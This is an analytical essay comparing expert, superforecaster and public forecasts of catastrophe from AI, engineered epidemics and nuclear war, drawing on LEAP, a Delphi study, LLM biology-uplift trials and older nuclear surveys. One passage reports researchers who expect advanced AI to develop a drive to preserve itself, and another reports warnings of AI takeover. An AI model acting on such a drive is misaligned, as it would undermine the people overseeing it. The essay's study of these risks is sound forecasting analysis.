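Panels and surveys include many more people than the 22 in FRI's adversarial collaboration, but their results differ widely. The median expert on one panel gives AI a 0.3% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2030, while another panel puts the chance of catastrophic harm from a single category of AI risk at 21.5% over the same period. Much of the difference comes from what each study counts as a catastrophe, and some from whom the organisers asked.

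### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in regular waves since 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, describes a selected group of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy. At launch, they included 68 economists, 76 computer scientists (more than half of them professors) and 76 people from industry (about a quarter of whom worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia). Many of the same people answer in successive waves, so FRI can tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because different people replied.

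The white paper attributes about half of the total variation in the experts' forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to disagreement between people. Suppose one expert expects AI to use 5% of US electricity in 2030, another expects 9%, and each estimate has a standard deviation of two percentage points. Each forecast then has a variance of 4, and the variance between the two central estimates is also 4. If both experts moved their central estimates to 7% but remained as uncertain as before, the total variance would fall from 8 to 4. This split comes from the panel's early questions and may not hold for forecasts of catastrophe.

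### Catastrophe after slow or rapid progress

In LEAP's ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, respondents estimated the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, 2026). They also estimated it under a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which introduces a set of forecasts by AI models, reports the experts' medians without either assumption.

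| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| No assumption about progress | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one for 2050 and 2100, and more than twelve times as high for 2030. The scenarios specify only how far AI has come by 2030, so even in the slow one AI could overtake people during the following seventy years. Experts who put the risk at 2% in the slow scenario may therefore expect very capable AI later in the century but think it less dangerous if it comes gradually. Their written reasons support this reading, since both optimists and pessimists argued that fast progress leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. However, speed alone may not explain the fivefold difference,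 because a world where AI advances rapidly might also be one where governments have failed to regulate it.

Experts in this wave also estimated the risk of catastrophes of the same size from any cause. Their median for 2100 was 10% with no assumption about AI progress and 15% assuming rapid progress. Subtracting the medians for AI-caused catastrophes leaves 5% in both cases. The subtraction is rough because medians need not add up, but it suggests that experts expect faster AI progress to increase the risk from AI without much changing other risks. The median expert attributed about 67% of the total risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

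Those shares vary partly because respondents had different ideas of what counts as caused by AI. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it would become so involved in every kind of disaster that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others treated the main dangers apart from AI as substantial in their own right. For example, two people could agree on the chance of an attack in which terrorists used a chatbot to help design a pathogen, but disagree about whether AI had caused it.

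### Where experts and superforecasters nearly agree

The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the ninth wave gives catastrophe medians only for experts, but it gives medians for both experts and superforecasters on a much smaller disaster. This is an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert put its probability at 62% and the median superforecaster at 70%, while the public's figure was 35%. Assuming such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2035 and a 25% chance by 2031. Respondents most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

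The superforecasters' higher figure is evidence that they don't give low probabilities to everything dramatic. They expect AI to do serious damage. But a global catastrophe would have to kill a tenth of humanity, about 16 million times the 50 deaths that satisfy this question, and the experts' median for 2050 drops from 62% for this question to 2% for a catastrophe. If experts and superforecasters still disagree about catastrophe, they must disagree mainly about how a bad accident or attack could grow into one. Panellists were divided on this, and some expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed that many people.

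Both groups also gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released the models.

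The two groups' timelines for AI are also close. In its eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence. It defined this as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

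Those dates are earlier than they would be without the assumption. An 80% chance that it ever happens, multiplied by a 50% chance that it happens by 2050 if it does, gives a 40% chance by 2050. On the same assumption, experts gave 2065 as the date by which it would be 75% likely, which works out at 60% overall. Their estimates therefore imply that it becomes more likely than not sometime between 2050 and 2065.

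The answer to the question also depends on panellists' opinions. This caused a related problem in an early LEAP report, which presented forecasts of how many panellists would choose an answer as if they were probabilities that the answer was true. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise the report, as commenters on its *Introducing LEAP* describe. Someone who is certain that AI progress will be slow should still answer 30% if they are sure that 30% of the panel will one day judge it to have been rapid. The eighth wave's question avoids this mistake because it asks for the probability that a majority will agree.

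Superforecasters again expected slightly faster progress than experts on a more concrete measure, the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete, which METR tracks. The median superforecaster expected that by 2028 an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected this by 2030, and the public by 2037.

### Whether the gap has narrowed since 2022

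The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts' in the XPT, but three years earlier than the experts' in LEAP's eighth wave. The two surveys used different definitions and had different participants. Better evidence of convergence comes from 264 experts and superforecasters in LEAP who answered the same question twice, about nine months apart. They rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards score 7, electricity 8 and agriculture 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap fell from 0.36 to 0.17.

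Events probably did more than argument to bring this about. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the following 18 months and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, so superforecasters had more catching up to do. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the eighth wave of its survey, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take people 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours.

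Superforecasters now seem to consider AI almost as important as experts do, but they are more optimistic about its effects. In the eighth wave, 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, compared with 57.5% of experts. Superforecasters resemble the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, who also expected powerful AI but doubted that it would kill people.

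The XPT's medians for an AI catastrophe by 2100 were 12% for AI experts and 2.13% for superforecasters. The LEAP experts' 5% is closer to the superforecasters' figure, but probably because FRI asked different experts, not because the gap has shrunk. The XPT attracted many people who worked on existential risk or had links to effective altruism, whereas LEAP set out to include economists, computer scientists and people from industry. Experts are less likely to have become calmer, since AI advanced faster than most of them expected in the four years between the two.

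A change in a panel's makeup can move its median a long way. Suppose that people who study existential risk put the danger at 12% and everyone else in the field puts it at 2%. A panel with 60 existential risk researchers and 40 others has a median of 12%, but reversing those numbers lowers the median to 2%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Superforecasters may also have changed their forecasts since 2022, so their old figure is a poor guide to their current view. FRI could settle the matter by asking the same panellists the ninth wave's question again and publishing both groups' medians.

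### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group, invites everyone who has published at leading AI conferences to take its surveys, rather than choosing experts by reputation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results of its 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. The questions about outcomes as bad as extinction were broader than LEAP's, because such an outcome could occur without killing a tenth of humanity, and not every version set a deadline.

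When a survey invites a whole profession, the organisers don't choose who counts as an expert, but the invited researchers still choose whether to reply. In the 2022 edition, 17% did. At that response rate, if 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of disaster, the share among everyone invited could in principle be anywhere from 7% to 90%. Neither extreme is plausible, but a modest bias is easy to imagine. If worried researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, a 40% share among respondents would mean a 25% share among everyone invited.

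The AI Impacts figures also don't explain why researchers disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) looked for reasons by asking 111 people with machine learning experience how much they agreed with nine statements. ("P(doom)" is a nickname for a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.) The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves.

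A person's estimate of the probability of extinction may therefore follow from their general picture of what AI is, much as Rosenberg and colleagues suspected. But the clusters were loose. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that people generally overstate those risks, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, because someone who thinks the danger is 1% can believe both that researchers should work on it and that those who say 20% are exaggerating.

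Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew least about AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, or had heard only the name. (The paper's abstract says that only 21% had heard of the idea, which is hard to reconcile with the 37% who claimed at least a little knowledge of it.) Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. Perhaps they should, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to learn about AI safety. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration studied the case for concern for weeks and barely changed their views.

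The sample is also small and unusual. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, where Field was a fellow. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They disagreed much more strongly than academics did with the claim that we can always turn AI off (1.29 against 2.93 on a five-point scale), but a group this small, drawn mostly from one programme, can't represent the field.

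### The 2026 Delphi study

The 21.5% figure comes from *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a study that recruited 272 people from 37 countries. It used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's anonymous answers in between. Participants had to have worked for two years in a relevant job or produced three substantial pieces of research on AI governance and risk. MIT's summary for general readers, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists professors, government policymakers, risk managers from financial firms and staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes among the participants.

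The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk, from loss of privacy to weapons. In September 2025, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm for each risk they knew about, to show how bad they thought it would get over the next five years, and they could give reasons. In October they saw histograms of everyone's answers and the anonymous comments, and could revise their own answers. This step was repeated in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

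Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", if governments and companies took no new measures. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons development. If governments and companies made practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, that figure fell to 12%, and five risks stayed above 10%.

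These numbers cover much smaller events than the LEAP experts' 0.3% by 2030, so the large gap doesn't necessarily mean that the two groups disagree. The Delphi study counted harm as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or did over $100 billion in damage, while LEAP's threshold was more than 800 million deaths. MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap* lists other catastrophic harms, including authoritarian lock-in and a global breakdown of trust, and experts rated each risk by the worst level that any type of harm reached. Saeri and colleagues raised the financial threshold from $10 billion during pilot testing because some AI risks already caused more damage than that every year.

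LEAP's question about smaller disasters is a better comparison because it has the same financial threshold. Multiplying the experts' 62% for 2050 by their one-in-four chance that the event would happen by 2031 gives about 16%, which is close to the Delphi figures for the most serious risks. The comparison is only approximate, since 50 deaths were enough to count for LEAP and a collapse of democracy was enough for the Delphi study, but the two panels may not disagree very much.

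The Delphi figures are also averages, while LEAP reports medians. A few very high answers can pull an average well above the median. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, so the average and median for those outcomes are likely to be far apart.

Participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be especially worried about their own subjects. The order changed when all the experts chose their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI ranked twentieth for severity but eighth among these concerns.

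The 18 risks also overlap, so their probabilities can't simply be combined, and experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, that figure would be 85%. If they all described the same few disasters, it could be close to 21.5%.

### Whether agreement in a Delphi study shows accuracy

Repeated rounds can improve forecasts because experts can correct their misreadings of definitions and share important facts. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous professor, but people may still move towards the middle of the group just because they feel uncomfortable being outliers.

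If every participant sees the group's average and moves halfway towards it, the distance between any two forecasts halves, but the average stays the same and is no closer to the truth. A smaller spread therefore doesn't show that a Delphi process has made a group more accurate. To find out, researchers would have to compare the group's first and last forecasts with what happened.

Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus only on who was vulnerable to each risk and who was responsible for dealing with it, so they neither found nor claimed to find agreement on the probability of catastrophe. Their standard for consensus was strict, requiring at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to be exactly on it. They describe the catastrophe figures as summaries of what experts believe, and warn that their participants may be less well calibrated than practised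 forecasters. MIT's summary omits this caution and says that 18 risks "carry" at least a 10% probability of catastrophe.

The forecasts can be checked fairly soon because they run only to September 2030. The panel gave eighteen risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by then if nobody takes new measures, and six others at least a 5% chance, so the expected number reaching that level is at least 2.1. This holds even if the risks are connected, though connections make it more likely that none will reach that level or that several will together. If none did, that would be some evidence against the panel's forecasts, but not decisive evidence, particularly if governments had acted in the meantime.

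### Public warnings by named researchers

Some well-known researchers put the risk much higher than the median LEAP expert does. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, September 2026) reports that Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". By November, Christiano was calling the risk of an AI takeover within three years "high". "AISN #81" (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. The median LEAP expert gave a 2% chance to a less extreme event over a period more than twice as long.

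Only Hubinger's statement contains a number. "Meaningful" could describe a probability of 2% or 30%, and people could lose control of AI without anyone dying. The meaning of a number can also change as people repeat it. The Forecasting Research Institute says Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. The September 2025 article it links to describes the figure as Amodei's "p-doom", a looser term that people also use for outcomes short of extinction.

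Reporters also have little reason to seek comment from a researcher who puts the risk at 0.5%, and such a researcher has little reason to issue a warning. The best-known individual estimates are therefore likely to be very high or very low. Field's examples are Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the risk at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. High public estimates are compatible with a low panel median. For example, a tenth of LEAP's 339 experts could put the risk of catastrophe by 2100 at 25% or more while the median remained at 5%.

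People who work at leading AI companies may also know things that other experts don't, because they see models before release. But only about 20 of LEAP's original experts worked for the five leading companies, so the panel's median would hardly change even if unreleased models had alarmed all of them.

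## Expert forecasts of biological and nuclear catastrophe

Experts and superforecasters might disagree about AI because AI is new or because it attracts experts with unusual views. If either explanation is right, they should disagree less about older dangers. FRI has asked both groups about epidemics and nuclear war. They gave similar forecasts of a human-caused epidemic, but the experts' median forecast for a nuclear catastrophe was five times the superforecasters'.

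### Epidemics caused by people

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. Both groups estimated the probability that humans would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or about 3% over ten years if the annual risk stayed the same.

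FRI then asked how the forecasts would change in thirteen scenarios about large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In one, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert's forecast in that scenario was 1.5%. FRI describes the superforecasters' results as similar, so the two groups were much closer than on extinction from AI, where their forecasts differed eightfold.

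The size of the disaster may explain the difference. A global catastrophe would have to kill about 8,000 times as many people as this epidemic. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that superforecasters in the XPT, which asked about disasters on that scale, generally gave lower figures than biorisk experts. For a disaster with a much lower threshold, an AI disaster with at least 50 deaths, LEAP's superforecasters likewise gave a slightly higher probability than its experts.

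Six experts and five superforecasters also gave similar medians when they reviewed a second biorisk estimate. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases to put the yearly risk of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15%, rising to 1.0% if AI gave many more science graduates the necessary skills. Both groups could see the report's estimate when they answered, so they may have stayed close to it.

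Experts' forecasts implied that safeguards could remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. The median expert put the yearly risk of an epidemic at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models proprietary and stopped users from bypassing the models' safeguards, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

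### A test that AI passed years early

Most participants did not expect AI to match the top virologists until after 2030. FRI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio then tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had already done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) found that o3 scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test's text-only questions. Neither the experts' knowledge of biology nor the superforecasters' general forecasting skill kept them from misjudging the timing.

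The experts' conditional forecasts implied that the news should raise their estimate of the risk about fivefold, but a later survey again found a median of 0.3%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) describes this survey, in which FRI questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after o3's result. The question was slightly broader than before, because an outbreak that did $1 trillion in damage also counted.

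This suggests that the 1.5% is a poor guide to what experts think now, although the two surveys had different samples, so it doesn't show that anyone failed to update as they said they would. People who imagine AI passing a hard virology test may also imagine it being very useful in laboratories. If it passes and little else seems to have changed, they may decide that the test mattered less than they had thought.

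### The trial with novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how much such AI helps beginners in practice. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading LLMs, including o3, without the usual safety filters. All participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless.

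Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) and five of the 76 without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. Nine successes are too few to support a firm conclusion. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it.

Partial progress is more informative. The LLM group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 68.8% of its members succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that LLMs made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The models available that summer probably helped novices a little, and a very large effect is unlikely.

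The participants may not have used the models as effectively as they could have. Forty percent of the LLM group never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Novices did much better on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that LLMs enabled people with limited training in biology to perform at or above expert level. Apparently, beginners can get expert-level answers from a model and still fail at laboratory work.

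The trial tested only one part of how AI could lead to an epidemic. The organisers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the tasks, and didn't ask anyone to carry out the whole process. The trial therefore can't show whether a novice could obtain what they needed, set up a laboratory, or produce and spread something dangerous. It also didn't test how much AI helps trained biologists, who are better at spotting wrong answers. The models it tested are well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

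### Forecasts of the trial

Parry and colleagues asked their respondents to predict the trial's results before they were known.

| Completed all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were furthest from the results, perhaps because skilled people forget how hard a task is for a beginner. However, with only 17 virologists, the differences between the groups were not statistically significant, and the results came from a single trial.

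Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimated probability of a major outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small partly because novices are only one source of the risk. The question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by people who already have the skills.

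The respondents' answers about a future trial fit this explanation. If LLMs raised novices' success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecast of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Those figures would make sense if novices accounted for 0.1% of the original 0.3%, and their share rose fivefold to 0.5% while the other 0.2% stayed the same.

Forecasts of an outbreak were also closer together in the second survey. They converged more than forecasts did over four months of argument in the XPT, possibly because of the trial's results. But respondents had also seen one another's forecasts, as in a Delphi study, and that alone could have narrowed the spread.

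Forecasters expected AI to pass the virology test later than it did and to help novices more than it did, so raising or lowering all their estimates of AI's abilities would not correct both errors.

### Nuclear catastrophe by 2045

FRI studied nuclear risk in 2024 with the Open Nuclear Network, which works to prevent the use of nuclear weapons. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger et al., 2024) defines a nuclear catastrophe as one or more incidents in which nuclear weapons kill more than 10 million people within five years. Participants were asked how likely such a catastrophe was by 2045.

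| Group | Respondents | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

About a quarter of the experts gave forecasts of 1% or less, at or below the superforecaster median. The other experts' forecasts varied very widely, and the gap between the expert and superforecaster medians is small compared with the range among the experts.

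This result weakens the explanation that the XPT's experts gave high figures because so many had links to effective altruism. FRI found most of the nuclear experts through professional organisations, think tanks and reports they had written, and required at least five years' relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. It also asked experts to nominate two people who would agree with them and two who would not. People who fear nuclear war may still be more likely to make a career of studying it. Experts at advocacy organisations tended to give higher forecasts and those with government ties lower ones, but the differences were not statistically significant.

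Beliefs about nuclear strategy don't explain the gap either. The two groups held similar views on whether deterrence is fragile and whether a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation. They disagreed much more about how likely certain dangerous events were.

| Event before 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 30% |
| Another state acquires them for the first time | 1% | 5% |
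| China invades Taiwan | 25% | 19% |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan kills more than 500 in a year | 20% | 6.5% |
| Fighting between Russia and the US kills more than 500 in a year | 5% | 1.8% |
| A country launches nuclear weapons because it wrongly believes it is under attack | 1.3% | 0.1% |
| A nuclear weapon explodes by accident | 1% | 0.05% |

Superforecasters thought the spread of nuclear weapons more likely than experts did. The largest gaps by far concern mistakes and accidents.

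Experts and superforecasters largely agreed about how much some of these events would change their forecasts. Both groups would roughly triple their forecast of catastrophe if Russia and the United States fought, which makes this question a better crux than most of those in the AI study. But such fighting probably won't happen, and its absence would do little to settle the disagreement. Under the averaging rule for conditional forecasts, peace between the two countries until 2030 would lower an expert's forecast only from 5% to about 4.4%, and a superforecaster's from 1% to 0.97%.

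### Policies to lower the nuclear risk

Both groups preferred the same two of the six general policies that FRI described. One was a secure communications network for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states to use in a crisis. The median expert thought it would cut the risk of catastrophe by 25%, and the median superforecaster thought 15%. The other was a "failsafe review", in which each of these states looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake. Experts expected this to cut the risk by 20% and superforecasters by 10%. Experts thought all six policies together would cut the risk by 50%, and superforecasters thought 42%.

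Neither group expected governments to act soon. Experts gave the network a 15% chance of being set up, or 25% if a campaign for it received $500 million. Superforecasters gave 10% and 18%. Multiplying each group's medians suggests that the campaign would lower the risk of catastrophe by roughly 0.125 percentage points on the experts' figures (10% of 25% of 5%) and 0.012 points on the superforecasters'. The groups agree about which nuclear policy to support, but the tenfold difference would matter to a donor choosing between nuclear risk and another cause.

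### Earlier nuclear surveys

Nuclear experts have been giving such probabilities for decades. The table converts their median estimates into a constant yearly risk, using some figures that Williams and colleagues collected.

| Survey | Event | Experts | Median | Risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Use of nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years | 11 | 29% | 0.68% |
| 2005 | Any nuclear attack within 10 years | 79 | 20% | 2.2% |
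| 2015 | A nuclear war deadlier than the Second World War within 25 years | 50 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2024 | More than 10 million nuclear deaths by 2045 | 110 | 5% | 0.24% |

The estimated yearly risk is much lower in the last two surveys, but experts have not necessarily become less worried. A single terrorist bomb would have counted in the 2005 survey, and most respondents thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out an attack.

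Superforecasters' answers are harder to reconcile. In 2022 they gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, or about 0.05% a year. In 2024 they gave the same yearly risk for an event with about one-eightieth as many deaths. Either the 2024 sample was less worried about nuclear war, or superforecasters paid little attention to the size of the disaster.

The 2005 figures come from *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005). Richard Lugar, who then chaired the US Senate's foreign relations committee, sent questions to 132 experts and received 85 replies. The respondents also gave a median chance of 20% for a major biological terrorist attack within ten years, and 40% for a radiological "dirty bomb" attack affecting a large part of a city.

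The experts' estimates of the probability of a nuclear attack ranged from 0 to 100%. In *Framing the Questions*, Scouras argues that most of these estimates must have been wrong because only one probability can be true. This assumes that there is a single true probability. Scouras's more practical criticism is that the survey didn't record the experts' reasoning or uncertainty, so readers can't tell whether the experts had different information, understood the question differently or were guessing.

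Nobody carried out a nuclear attack in the following decade. That refutes the four experts who had called one certain, but not the median expert, whose 20% forecast implied an 80% chance of no attack. Arms Control Wonk (2009) was therefore too strict in suggesting, four years after the survey, that the five-year estimates could be valid only if 2010 were a terrible year.

The survey's forecasts of how nuclear weapons would spread are better evidence that experts erred, because the experts largely agreed on them. Sixty of 77 expected two to five more countries to acquire nuclear weapons within ten years. At most one did (North Korea, which first tested a weapon in 2006). By 2024, experts gave only a 1% chance that any new country except Iran would acquire them by 2030, which may be an overcorrection.

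### What the past can anchor

Forecasters often start from a *base rate*, the frequency of similar events in the past. Natural pandemics have a historical record to estimate one from, and biorisk experts' and superforecasters' forecasts for them are fairly close. Williams reports that in the XPT, the experts gave a 0.85% chance, and superforecasters 1%, that a natural pathogen would cause a global catastrophe by 2100. Forecasters still argued about which centuries to include and how much to lower the historical rate to account for modern medicine. For a less extreme natural plague, the experts' figure was twice the superforecasters'.

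The count is less clear for epidemics that people cause, because scientists still dispute the origin of COVID-19. If it came from a laboratory, people have caused at least one epidemic with over 100,000 deaths in the eighty years since 1945. The rate would be about 1.2% a year, four times the median expert's forecast. If it came from animals, it is not evidence about the risk of human-caused epidemics. Neither count includes the effect of AI on people who would previously have lacked the skills to cause an epidemic.

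No nuclear catastrophe occurred between 1945 and 2024. The experts' forecast of a 5% chance by 2045 is equivalent to 0.24% a year, and at that rate the chance of avoiding a catastrophe over that period would have been 82%. At the superforecasters' rate of 0.05% a year, it would have been 96%. The absence of a catastrophe therefore favours the superforecasters' forecast by a factor of only 1.2. It is much stronger evidence against a risk of 4% a year, at which the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would have been only 4%.

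A forecast based on a count of zero depends on which rates are assumed to be plausible beforehand. If every yearly rate from 0 to 100% is assumed equally likely, 79 years without a catastrophe imply a 21% chance of one in the next 21. Another standard assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, implies 11%. Both results are well above either group's median, so most forecasters must have had other reasons for thinking the risk was low.

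Near misses add some evidence. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine reportedly ordered the crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and another officer talked him out of using it. Scouras points out that this became public only in 2002, so experts before then were judging the risk without knowing about one of the most serious incidents. Other incidents may still be secret.

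Even with a complete list of incidents, forecasters would have to judge how close each one came to war. Suppose there have been ten since 1945. The average risk was about 0.13% a year if each had a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, and about 1.3% if each had a 10% chance. The submarine incident can support a high estimate, because the world may have been lucky that one officer was aboard, or a low one, because the Soviet rule that three officers had to agree may have worked as intended. Participants in the 2024 study similarly disagreed about what would follow a future accident. Many thought an accidental nuclear explosion would make catastrophe more likely, but about 15% thought it would make it less likely, because the shock might lead governments to act.

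No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, yet the probability experts gave for such an explosion by 2030 was twenty times the superforecasters'. That empty record constrains forecasts much less than the records of asteroids and natural pandemics do. If the experts' forecast had applied since 1945, the chance of no accidental explosion by 2024 would have been 87%, compared with 99% for the superforecasters' forecast.

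## How the wording of a question changes the probability

Experts put the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion at 1%, and superforecasters put it at 0.05%. People can agree that an event seems very unlikely and still give it very different probabilities. FRI also surveyed members of the public alongside the XPT. Their estimates of the probability of extinction fell by a factor of more than half a million when FRI changed the way it asked the question.

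### Percentages and odds

FRI recruited 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US according to Williams, and gave them some of the tournament's questions. The graduates gave percentages for the probability of human extinction by 2100 from any cause and from AI. Their medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts on both questions.

FRI then surveyed the same pool of people again, showing them ten examples of events and their probabilities. These included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time respondents estimated the chance of extinction by filling in the X in "1-in-X".

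| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage, no examples | Median as odds, with examples | First median divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

With eight billion people alive, a 2% risk of extinction amounts to 160 million expected deaths, and a 1-in-30-million risk amounts to about 270.

FRI changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result does not show how much each contributed. Respondents were also answering a second time, so some may have thought harder. Separating the effects would require randomly assigning respondents to four groups that answer in either percentages or odds, with or without examples.

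In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that FRI removed the lowest probabilities from the list in a later variant, and several respondents chose the lowest number still on it. The examples strongly affected at least these respondents' answers. Karger thinks they may have had no idea how small the probability was, or they may have used the bottom of the list to mean "very unlikely". In the second case, their answer is a ranking, so multiplying it by eight billion makes no sense.

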